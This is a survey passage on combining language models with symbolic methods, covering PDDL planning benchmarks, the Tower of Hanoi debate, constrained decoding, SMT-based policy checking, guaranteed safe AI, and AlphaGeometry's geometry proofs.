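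### Frontier models on 360 new tasks

Frontier language models can now plan, contrary to earlier claims, as Corrêa and colleagues showed in a study revised in 2026. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, and some tasks led to plans of over 1,000 steps.

Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and could not use tools, so it could not write a search program or call a planner. VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. Any valid plan counted, regardless of length.

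Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234, while DecStar solved 227 and LAMA 204. Language models improved quickly, from no tasks solved by GPT-3.5 to 20 by GPT-4.1 and 205 by GPT-5.

Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name in the files with a random string. The planners' scores stayed the same, but every model that had solved any tasks scored lower. GPT-4.1 dropped to zero, and DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 157 to 93. The table shows how many tasks each solved out of 45 in each domain.

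| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled names | GPT-5 | GPT-5, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches for children with allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (a lift carrying passengers) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
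| Sokoban (pushing boxes in a maze) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gained most of its lead over the planner in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same short pattern many times. It did much worse than the planner in Rovers and Sokoban. Its overall lead was only 11 tasks, which may be due to chance. In Transport, it solved four more tasks with scrambled names than with real ones, although scrambling should not make a task easier.

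The model and the planner are good at different things, so a program that ran both and kept any plan VAL accepts would solve more tasks than either alone. Based on the domain totals, Scorpion Maidu and Gemini 3.1 Pro would solve at least 279 tasks between them.

In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a scrambled domain, for example identifying a puzzle about pushing things around a grid as Sokoban. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains. Recognition might have helped it in those four domains, but it does not explain why the model did so well on scrambled tasks. Scrambling reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in the domains it recognised and by seven in the others, where it had solved more to begin with. It wrote far more reasoning for scrambled tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

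Language models need far more computing resources than classical planners. Planners use a single processor core and often finish in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models use orders of magnitude more energy and time. The models also don't guarantee that a plan is valid, so a user still needs VAL to check it.

Classical planners are still clearly better than language models at finding shortest plans. A* with an admissible heuristic guarantees that no shorter plan exists, which a language model cannot do. Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld by putting every block on the table and building the towers from scratch, which takes unnecessary moves when part of a tower is already correct.

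Smaller models can still gain a lot from a planning program. *EvoPlan* (2026) combined PDDL planning with Qwen3-32B, which people can run on their own hardware. It solved 74.0% of Blocksworld tasks with misleading names and 78.7% with random ones. The language models that planned directly in the same comparison solved none of either kind. This is not a limit on language models in general, since Gemini 3.1 Pro does better.

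Training a small model only for planning has been less successful. PlanGPT, whose design resembles GPT-2, learned from 70,000 problems that an ordinary planner had solved. *A complementary study on PlanGPT* (Abdelkader, Fiorino and Pellier, 2026) found it no better than greedy search. PlanGPT also needs a separate model for each domain.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known evidence against reasoning models comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. This takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, or 7 for three discs, 127 for seven, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

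In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini to solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing out every move without using code. Claude was nearly perfect with five discs. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs and fell to almost zero beyond that. As the puzzles became too large for them, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not learned to reason in a general way.

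One reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), asked similar models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs, instead of the list of moves, and reported very high accuracy. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes this widely shared reply as AI-generated, full of errors and written as a joke. It is still plausible that models can write the program, because the standard version is only a few lines long and appears in many textbooks. For the same reason, writing it shows little about reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to test whether a model could follow the steps itself.

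Critics also found that some versions of Apple's river-crossing puzzle had no solution (*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, 2025). Shojaee and colleagues dropped the versions with six or more pairs of people and noted that models were already failing with three pairs, a version that takes only 11 moves to solve.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) explains the collapse as an accumulation of small random errors. If a model got each move right with probability 0.99, it would complete 127 moves 28% of the time, 255 moves 8% of the time and 1,023 moves almost never. A steady error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse. Apple's own results support this explanation, since models given the solution method in the prompt still failed at about the same puzzle size. This suggests that their main difficulty was carrying out the method without a slip rather than finding it.

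Shojaee and colleagues tested a related explanation, that the models failed because they choose each token partly at random. They switched off this randomness in DeepSeek-R1, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight discs. This rules out random token choice as the main cause, but a model can still make mistakes when its token choices aren't random.

Language models can solve longer puzzles when their error rate is reduced. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the Tower of Hanoi into single moves, asks language models for each move several times and takes a vote. It completed the 20-disc version, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. However, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and argues that accuracy still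 collapses once a puzzle is long enough.

### A robot that plans with PDDL

Marcus regards a robot experiment at Tufts University as vindication of the Apple study. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of system on the Tower of Hanoi, played with blocks by a simulated robot arm. One was π0, a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements.

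The other was a neurosymbolic system. A logic program used 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves, in which people had labelled the situations, to work out the puzzle's rules and write them in PDDL. The classical planner Metric-FF then found the plan, an image-recognition network located the blocks, and small neural networks carried out each move. Duggan and colleagues trained π0 on 300 demonstrations of the puzzle itself. They also tested a version of π0 that received a correct plan, one instruction at a time.

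| | Neurosymbolic system | π0 alone | π0 with a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move (% success) | 99 | 87 | 59.6 |
| Three blocks (% success) | 95 | 34 | 0 |
| Four blocks (% success) | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| Training energy (megajoules) | 0.85 | 68.5 | 64.9 |
| Energy per three-block attempt (kilojoules) | 0.83 | 7.96 | 6.94 |

The neurosymbolic system did better on every measure and used about 80 times less energy in training. But much of its advantage on the three-block puzzle came from better handling of the blocks rather than better planning. The puzzle takes seven moves. If π0 completed each move 87% of the time, independently of the others, it would finish the puzzle 38% of the time, close to the 34% it achieved. The same calculation for the neurosymbolic system gives 93%, and it achieved 95%. Duggan and colleagues report that π0 failed mainly because it missed grasps.

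The version of π0 given a correct plan did even worse, so a planner alone would not have fixed the problem. π0's training software also applied a conversion that this dataset didn't need, though Duggan and colleagues say that switching it off did not change the overall pattern.

The planner mattered more with four blocks, which neither system had seen in training. Metric-FF only had to produce a longer plan. Both versions of π0 tended to repeat the opening of the three-block puzzle, which puts the first block on the wrong platform when there are four. The version given the correct plan did this even when its instructions named the right platform.

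Duggan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 as a planner, giving it pictures of the start and the goal. Of its 50 plans, 84% were optimal and the rest were invalid, and each took about a minute. They concluded that such models are unreliable planners, which is reasonable if a robot has to be right every time. Marcus acknowledges that the winning system was built for this one puzzle.

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) used a vision-language model to explore a simulated home and fill in a PDDL problem file, then used symbolic search to find the plan. This system completed between 90.3% and 99.5% of household tasks, depending on the simulator and the model, and a small model with the search outperformed much larger ones without it. *SkipVLA* (2026) used classical planning on a real robot for some of the steps otherwise handled by two vision-language-action models. In successful trials of three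 simple tasks, energy use per trial fell by 52.4% for one model and 29.1% for the other.

### Why these results are compatible

The studies by Corrêa, Shojaee and Duggan and their colleagues seem to disagree about whether neural networks can plan, but they tested different abilities.

| | Frontier planning study | Apple study | Tufts study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Reasoning models up to 2026 | Reasoning models from early 2025 | A robot-control model |
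| Input | PDDL files | Rules in English | Camera images and a short command |
| Training for the task | None specifically | None specifically | 300 demonstrations |
| Output | A list of actions | A list of moves | Arm movements |
| Longest success or typical failure | One valid plan with 1,729 steps | Collapse from about 127 to 255 moves | 34% success at 7 moves |

The robot model's failures on a seven-move puzzle therefore reveal little about Gemini 3.1 Pro, which only had to write out its plans, not carry them out. Gemini's results also don't show that a neural network can control a robot arm over a long task. In both the Apple study and the frontier study, models fail as tasks grow, though the newer models fail at larger sizes. Gemini 3.1 Pro still left 115 of the 360 tasks unsolved.

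### Translating a person's goal into PDDL

All the planners in these comparisons started from a formal goal, which somebody has to write. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested whether language models can write such goals from natural-language descriptions. They work at Filuta AI, a company that uses planning to test video games. A tester might want a player to build a certain tank and still have at least 1,000 units of resources. In PDDL, the resource condition is `(<= 1000 (resources p1))`.

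Employees wrote 90 goals for eight domains, four from planning competitions and four modelled on games. More than half the goals came from people who had never used PDDL. Six models from 2025 received the domain file, a list of objects and the goal in English. Only 45 of the goals could be expressed in their domain. For each of the others, the correct answer was to say that it couldn't be.

Gemini 2.5 Flash got 96% of the goals right, and GPT-4.1 scored lowest, at 92%. Only one answer across all six models had invalid syntax. Most mistakes came from misjudging whether a request could be expressed as a PDDL goal. Each model wrote a goal for an inexpressible request two to four times, and refused an expressible one up to three times. Earlier prompts had produced many more goals for inexpressible requests, until the researchers added reasons why a goal might not be expressible. Accuracy had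 also dropped when they included the full list of starting facts for large problems.

The models had the easiest part of the formalisation, because an expert had already written each domain file and a game can supply its own starting facts. Balyo and colleagues think language models cannot yet replace experts in writing domain files, though a single file can serve hundreds of tests.

VAL checks the plan only against the written goal, so a mistranslated goal is as hard to catch as a mistranslated formula was in Logic-LM.

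## Restricting a model's output with grammars, ontologies and rules

The symbolic programs described so far mostly run before or after the language model writes its text. A program can also intervene while the model is writing, by ruling out any text that breaks a grammar or is not on a list. Other programs check the finished answer against a set of facts or rules.

### Masking forbidden tokens

In constrained decoding, a program sets to zero the probability of every token that cannot lead to permitted text. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.

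The permitted text is often a record in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. A schema lists the record's fields and what each may contain. Suppose a clinic's schema allows three drugs, ibuprofen, paracetamol and amoxicillin, at a dose of at most 1,000 mg. When the model reaches the drug field, it might give warfarin a probability of 0.5, ibuprofen 0.3, paracetamol 0.15 and amoxicillin 0.05. The program removes warfarin, so the remaining probabilities add up to Z = 0.5. Dividing by Z raises them to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

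To find the permitted tokens quickly, the program first turns the schema into an automaton, a set of states and rules for moving between them. In one state, the automaton accepts only tokens that begin one of the three drug names. Formats with nested brackets need a pushdown automaton, which also keeps a stack of the brackets it still has to close. As *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) explains, the vocabulary is finite, so a program can calculate the moves for every state and token in advance. This keeps the slowdown modest. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a book of measurements on running language models, reports that enforcing JSON slowed two models by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27.

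Masking works one token at a time, so it can produce answers the model would not have given by itself. Suppose the model writes numbers digit by digit and, without masking, would write a dose of 1500 with probability 0.6 and 500 with probability 0.4. The digits 1, 5 and 0 are all permitted, because 1, 15 and 150 are legal doses. Another 0 would break the limit, so the number has to end there. The program therefore produces 150 with probability 0.6 and 500 with probability 0.4. If it had instead rejected each illegal answer after it was complete and sampled again, it would have produced 500 every time. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, call token-by-token masking myopic for this reason, and note that sampling exactly from the model's distribution over legal answers is intractable in general, so researchers approximate it.

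The schema guarantees that the record has the right form, but not that its contents are correct. A patient allergic to penicillin can still get a valid record for 500 mg of amoxicillin. If the patient needs none of the three drugs, the model must name one anyway, unless the clinic has added "none" to the list.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) found the same gap when testing five small models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, between 78.6% and 100% of each model's outputs matched the schema, and with constraints all of them did. Constraints eliminated some errors, such as a price written as the text "$4.98" instead of the number 4.98. But when the task was to search the web and then send an email, the smallest model called only the search tool even with constraints, because the schema accepted a list with one call. Another model made both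 calls and got full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Larger models have the problem too. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. The researchers also ran three of the models with the schema enforced, and the share of right values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

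Results are similar for tool calls, the requests that models send to other software. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B wrote valid calls every time without schema enforcement, and enforcing the schema left the share of correct calls at about 55%. Mistral also called a tool in 54% of the cases where no tool was suitable.

### The effect on reasoning

Restricting a model's output format may also make it reason worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported this for the models of the time. GPT-4o mini solved 94.6% of the GSM8K school math problems in free text, 87.0% in JSON mode (a setting that makes a model's output valid JSON) and 91.7% with an enforced schema. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a fixed set of answers, JSON mode often helped. Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. When asked to join the last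 letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so its reasoning came too late to help.

Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, written for .txt, a company that sells constrained decoding software, replied that Tam and colleagues had used different prompts for the two conditions. One JSON prompt told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. When Kurt reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, constrained output scored higher than unconstrained output on all three, by 78% to 77%, 77% to 73%, and 44% to 41%. The largest gap, four points, is only six questions out of 150, so these results are too weak to show that constraints help, but they do cast doubt on the large losses in the original study.

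Later studies separated the effects of requesting a format in the prompt from those of enforcing it during decoding, which Tam and colleagues had largely mixed together. Lee and colleagues tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. For the six open-weight models, requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when the format was only requested. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when a grammar forced it to write XML, a format similar to JSON, because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation.

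*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports nearly the opposite pattern on 200 GSM8K problems. The figures are percentages of problems solved with the models' separate thinking mode turned off.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, enforcement lowered Qwen3-8B's score only slightly, by about two points in one study and 1.2 in the other. They differ on the request, which lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 6.6 points on Lee and colleagues' tasks but raised it by 4.2 on GSM8K, perhaps because GSM8K is much easier. Llama's 25-point drop is the outlier, and a developer can discover a weakness like that only by testing the particular model.

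Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proved in *Constrained Decoding* that masking cannot lower accuracy if the schema permits the right answer and if the prompt and the reasoning before the answer are the same with and without masking. Masking divides the probability that the model writes the right answer by the product of the values of Z along the way. Since no Z is greater than 1, the probability stays the same or rises.

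If 500 mg was the right dose in the clinic example, its probability is 0.4 with or without the limit. The limit changes only the wrong answer. A dose of 1,500 mg fails a simple check, while 150 mg passes it, so accuracy stays the same but the error is harder to notice.

The proof also does not settle how constraints on the reasoning itself affect accuracy, so it is consistent with losses like Llama's. In experiments on eleven open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding matched or beat free decoding when the prompts were the same. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from constraints that used knowledge of the task, such as requiring exactly four letters when joining the last letters of four names. They tested these constraints mainly on that toy task.

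Most researchers now recommend letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final answer. Lee and colleagues had the model answer in free text and then reformat its answer in a second step, which significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened two. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), a free draft before the constrained answer raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 15.2% to 39.0%. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) combine the two steps in a single pass, switching the constraint on when the model writes a trigger token.

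Reasoning models already work roughly this way. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (2026) found OpenAI's o3 less sensitive to output format than GPT-4o, and even for GPT-4o it found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

### Ontologies and knowledge graphs

A schema can list three drugs but not the many facts that make one of them unsuitable for a particular patient. An ontology, like the one in Cyc, defines kinds of things and the relations between them. A knowledge graph uses these kinds and relations to store individual facts, usually as triples such as (Ana, is allergic to, penicillins) and (amoxicillin, is a kind of, penicillin). There are three main ways to use a knowledge graph with a language model.

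In the simplest method, a program looks up the triples about Ana and the drugs and adds them to the prompt. This helps if the graph contains the relevant fact and the program finds it, but the model can still fail to use the fact or draw the wrong conclusion from it.

A program can also limit the answer to paths that exist in the graph. It stores the permitted names in a trie, a tree in which each branch spells out one name token by token, and masks every token that would leave the tree. If the model starts from Ana, it can mention only conditions that Ana has and drugs that the graph links to those conditions. Every link in the answer is in the graph, but the path may not answer the question. If asked about Ana's ear infection, the model could still follow a valid path from Ana to asthma to an inhaler.

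The third way is to reject finished statements that violate the ontology. If the ontology allows only people to have allergies, a program can reject "amoxicillin is allergic to Ana". It would accept "Ana is allergic to ibuprofen" even if that were false, because the statement has the right form, as most false statements do. Rejecting every statement missing from the graph would catch more errors, but it would also reject true statements that nobody has entered.

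*LEGIT* (2026) describes a system of the second kind for Uber Eats, a food delivery service. A model writes pages of search results, and a program restricts it to identifiers in two live indexes, one listing the stores that serve each area and the other listing the items that each store sells. The indexes ensure that an item exists, but not that the customer will want it. The researchers removed one restriction at a time. Without the two indexes, the model offered stores that could not deliver to the customer and items that were not on the menu. When they removed every restriction, including the grammar, a program could not read any of the pages.

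These restrictions depend on accurate, current data. Restaurants close and dishes sell out, so an hour-old index can permit an order that nobody can fill. A delivery service has to keep its menus current anyway, so using them to restrict a model adds little expense. A clinic that built a graph of drugs and allergies only to check a language model would have to pay for all of the graph's upkeep, as DEC did for XCON, where about half the rules changed every year.

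### Turning a policy into formulas

Schemas and graphs express conditions poorly, such as when a customer is entitled to something. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues at Amazon (2025), describes Automated Reasoning checks, the company's cloud service for handling such conditions. A language model translates a policy document into SMT rules, and people can guide the translation. Each rule has a formal version and a plain-language version, according to *VERAFI* (2025), a paper about financial software that borrows the method. When a chatbot answers a customer, the service translates the exchange into the variables used in the rules, and a solver tests the answer against them.

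Suppose a shop's policy is that a refund is due exactly when days ≤ 30 and the item is unopened. As a formula, this is

refund ↔ (days ≤ 30 ∧ unopened).

A solver can test a chatbot's conclusion in two steps. First it searches for a situation in which the policy, the customer's facts and the conclusion are all true. If there is none, the conclusion contradicts the policy. Then it replaces the conclusion with its opposite and searches again. If there is no such situation, the conclusion follows from the policy. If both searches succeed, the policy leaves the question open.

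| Customer | Chatbot | Translation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I bought it 45 days ago and haven't opened it." | A refund is due. | days = 45, unopened, refund | Contradicts the policy |
| "I bought it five weeks ago and haven't opened it." | A refund is due. | days = 5, unopened, refund | Follows from the policy |
| "Who pays the return postage?" | The shop pays. | No variable for postage | Nothing to test |

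In the first case, the solver catches the error because 45 is more than 30. In the second, the solver confirms a wrong answer because the translation has turned five weeks into five days. In the third, the policy has no rule about postage. If the answer is "a refund is due and we pay the postage" and the service confirms the refund, the customer may assume that it has checked the postage too.

A model can also mistranslate the policy. If it drops the word "exactly", it might write (days ≤ 30 ∧ unopened) → refund. This formula requires a refund when both conditions hold but doesn't rule one out otherwise, so the solver no longer finds a contradiction in the first case and reports only that the policy leaves the question open. The mistake affects everyone who relies on the policy, so checking the policy's formulas is more important than checking any single answer.

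To reduce errors in translating answers, the service translates each one several times and checks whether the formulas are logically equivalent. If one translation had days = 35 and another days = 5, the formulas would not be equivalent, and the service could avoid confirming the answer. Like LINC's vote among ten translations, this check cannot detect a mistake that every translation shares.

Bayless and colleagues report that the service exceeds 99% soundness, with a false positive rate near zero in identifying valid statements. So when it confirms a statement, the statement almost always follows. These results come from Amazon's own benchmarks of its product. The figure is below 100% because the benchmarks measure the whole process, including the translation. Soundness does not measure how many correct answers the service fails to confirm. An independent test would need to measure both,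 on policies that Amazon did not choose.

Researchers outside Amazon are working on the translation problem. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett had a model translate statements, including ones from the Texas Transportation Code, into logic, back into English, and into logic again. If the two formulas are not equivalent, a translation step has gone wrong, and a repair program tries to fix it. If they are equivalent, that is weaker evidence that the translation is correct. For example, if the model turns "five weeks" into days = 5, an accurate translation back into English gives "five days", which becomes days = 5 again, so the formulas match even though both are wrong.

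### Rules that appear only in the prompt

Putting the rules in the prompt and letting the model apply them takes much less work than enforcing them. *VERAFI* gives its financial rules to the model as guidance instead of using them to check the model's answers afterwards. This approach works only if the model follows the written rules even when they conflict with what it learned in training.

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a small C-like programming language. They gave models the language's formal rules and a program, and asked for the final values of its variables. In one version, they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that + meant subtraction and − meant addition. In another, they replaced the symbols with characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely seen. The table shows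 the percentage of 162 short programs that each model got right.

| Model | Normal rules | Swapped symbols | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| GPT-4o mini with chain of thought | 65 | 3 | 27 |

Most of the reasoning models could read the rules, since they could apply new rules to new symbols, and in a separate test most of the models matched the formal rules to English descriptions almost perfectly. They failed when a familiar symbol had a new meaning, because they fell back on the old meaning. The notation also mattered, as QwQ's score rose from 7% to 71% when the researchers wrote the same swapped rules in a different formal style.

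Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on harder programs. On computer-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, it got 69% right with normal rules and 39% with swapped symbols. When the models had to list every rule they applied and every intermediate state, the best score was 35%, even on the short programs.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. The pattern still matters for rules that differ from common practice. If a shop counts its 30 days from delivery and most shops count from purchase, a model may apply the usual rule, especially in a long conversation, while a solver uses only the rules it is given.

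### Guaranteed safe AI

Rule checking could also be applied to everything an AI system does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee, produced from three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states the property the system must have. A verifier shows, with a proof or a comparable assurance, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

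For example, suppose a pump gives a patient repeated doses of a drug, and the specification is that the drug's level in the blood never exceeds 10 units. In the world model, each dose raises the level by at most 4 units, and the body clears at least half of the drug before the next dose. If the level is at most 4 before a dose, it is at most 8 afterwards, and clearing half brings it back to at most 4. The level starts at zero, so it never exceeds 8, however many doses the pump gives.

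The guarantee depends on the world model. In a patient whose kidneys cleared only a fifth of the drug between doses, the peaks could be 4, 7.2, 9.8 and 11.8, so the fourth dose would exceed the limit. The proof would still be correct, but it would not apply to this patient.

Critics usually object that harm in the open world is much harder to specify than a drug level. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice may follow it, misunderstand it or pass it on, and nobody can write a formula for every way this could hurt someone. A specification that lists known harms will miss others, so a system that meets it may still be dangerous.

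Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, the world model need not be complete, since the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. It should cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include too much rather than too little. Developers who are unsure which world model or specification is right may use several, or a probability distribution over them.

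This works fairly well for uncertain numbers. A careful designer could assume the weakest kidneys of any patient the pump might treat, and accept smaller doses for everyone. The approach helps less with harms that nobody has thought to specify. It also fails if the world model allows for too much, because if a chatbot's advice could lead to almost anything, the verifier could not approve any advice. The proposal therefore looks most practical for narrow systems with measurable effects, where engineers already use formal methods.

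The world model remains a research problem. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent should learn both a predictive model of its surroundings and a symbolic version that a program can analyse formally. It cites earlier work in which researchers learned world models and measured how far the simplified version differed from the original, but the proposal is a research agenda, not a working system.

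In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) surveys 163 works on the safety of world models and warns that accurate predictions alone do not make a system safe. An error in what the system observes, remembers, plans or carries out can still lead to an unsafe decision, and the system may then learn from the result and repeat the mistake.

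## Mathematics: AlphaGeometry and proofs checked by Lean

Mathematics suits the combination of language models and symbolic programs better than refund policies do, because once someone states a theorem in a formal language, a program can check every step of a proof. Finding the proof is much harder, and for decades after the Logic Theorist, symbolic programs did that too. Since about 2024, language models have done most of the work of finding proofs, while symbolic programs check the results. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which came at the start of this change, the symbolic part still did nearly all the deduction.

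### How AlphaGeometry proves a theorem

AlphaGeometry uses a symbolic engine and a small language model to prove theorems about points, lines and circles. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested it on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students.

Like XCON, the engine uses forward chaining, applying a fixed set of geometric rules until they produce no new facts. A second component handles algebra by writing equalities between angles, lengths or ratios as linear equations and solving them together. For instance, it deduces that b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, because both b and d must equal half of a + c. The two components take turns until neither can add a fact, which usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.

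The engine cannot introduce a point that the problem doesn't mention, and many proofs need one. Trinh and colleagues illustrate this by proving that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB = AC.

1. The engine derives what it can from AB = AC and stops without reaching the goal.
2. The language model proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine starts again with two extra facts, that BD = DC and that D lies on the line BC.
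4. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, since AB = AC, BD = DC and they share AD. Their angles at B and C are therefore equal.
5. Because D lies on BC, these are also the angles of the original triangle, so the proof is complete.

If the engine had got stuck again, the model would have proposed another point. There are infinitely many possible points, so the system tries many of them. In each round, the model suggests 32 additions to each of up to 512 partial constructions, and the program keeps the 512 results that the model rates highest. The search stops after 16 rounds if it has found no proof. A useless point wastes time but should not make a proof wrong, because all the deductions come from the engine. Similarly, a poor heuristic can slow a planner down but should not make its plans invalid.

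### Training on random diagrams

Few geometry proofs exist in machine-readable form, so Trinh and colleagues used the engine to produce training data. A program generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, and the engine derived everything it could from each. For each conclusion, the program then traced the deductions backwards to find which starting facts the proof needed.

The proofs of some of those facts use points that aren't needed to state the theorem. Suppose a random diagram contains a triangle with AB = AC and the midpoint D of BC, and the engine derives that the angles at B and C are equal. The theorem can be stated without D, but the engine's proof uses it. The program therefore moves D from the statement into the proof, which creates a training example where adding D helps prove the theorem.

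After removing duplicates, Trinh and colleagues had 100 million theorems with proofs, and 9 million of the proofs added at least one point. None of the test problems was among the theorems. They trained the model on all 100 million and then again on the 9 million. The finished system solved 25 of 30 test problems, compared with 23 without the second stage of training and 21 without the first.

Lenat and Marcus had proposed using Cyc in a similar way, to generate training text for a language model. The geometry engine was better suited to this because it could derive an endless supply of true statements from a short list of rules, whereas people had to write Cyc's knowledge by hand.

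The tracing program also found that AlphaGeometry's proof of a 2004 IMO problem never used one of the given facts, that a certain point was the midpoint of a side. AlphaGeometry had therefore proved a more general theorem. The original problem also requires a point to lie between two others, which the general version does not guarantee.

### What the language model added

The 30 test problems are IMO geometry problems from 2000 onwards that people had translated into AlphaGeometry's formal language. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (December 2025), Duan, Liang and colleagues tested their own engine on the same problems, and it ran about 20 times faster. They also tested HAGeo, which uses this engine and chooses new points by hand-written heuristics, with no neural network. The table shows how many problems each system solved.

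| System | Trinh and colleagues, 2024 | Duan and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric rules only | 7 | – |
| Engine alone (rules and algebra) | 14 | 15 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 | – |
| Engine with older hand-written heuristics | 18 | – |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 24 |
| Engine with random points | – | 25 |
| HAGeo | – | 28 |

In the 2024 figures, the algebra component raised the number of problems solved by seven, and the language model raised it by another eleven. GPT-4, which had no special training in geometry, raised it by only one when used in place of that model.

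AlphaGeometry's score fell to 24 because Duan and colleagues found a mistake in its published proof of a 2020 problem. One step combined an angle measured from line NM with an angle measured from line NE as if M, N and E were collinear, which the proof had not established. The error was in the deduction, not in the language model's output, and Duan and colleagues suspect a programming mistake in the engine. SAT solvers write out proofs that a separate program checks, but no independent checker had caught this error. An IMO gold medallist checked HAGeo's proofs by hand.

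The result for random points is more damaging to the case for the language model. A program that added points at random solved 25 problems, one more than AlphaGeometry. Trinh and colleagues had not tried this, so the eleven extra problems solved in their test reflected the value of adding any points at all, as well as the model's skill in choosing them. The comparison is imperfect, because random points might have done worse with the original, slower engine.

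HAGeo makes better guesses by calculating the coordinates of every point in the diagram and searching for places where three or more lines or circles meet, or where a midpoint lies on another line or circle. It picks some of these candidates at random, adds them to the diagram and runs the engine again, up to 4,096 times for each problem. That is far fewer attempts than AlphaGeometry's search allows, and HAGeo needs no graphics processor.

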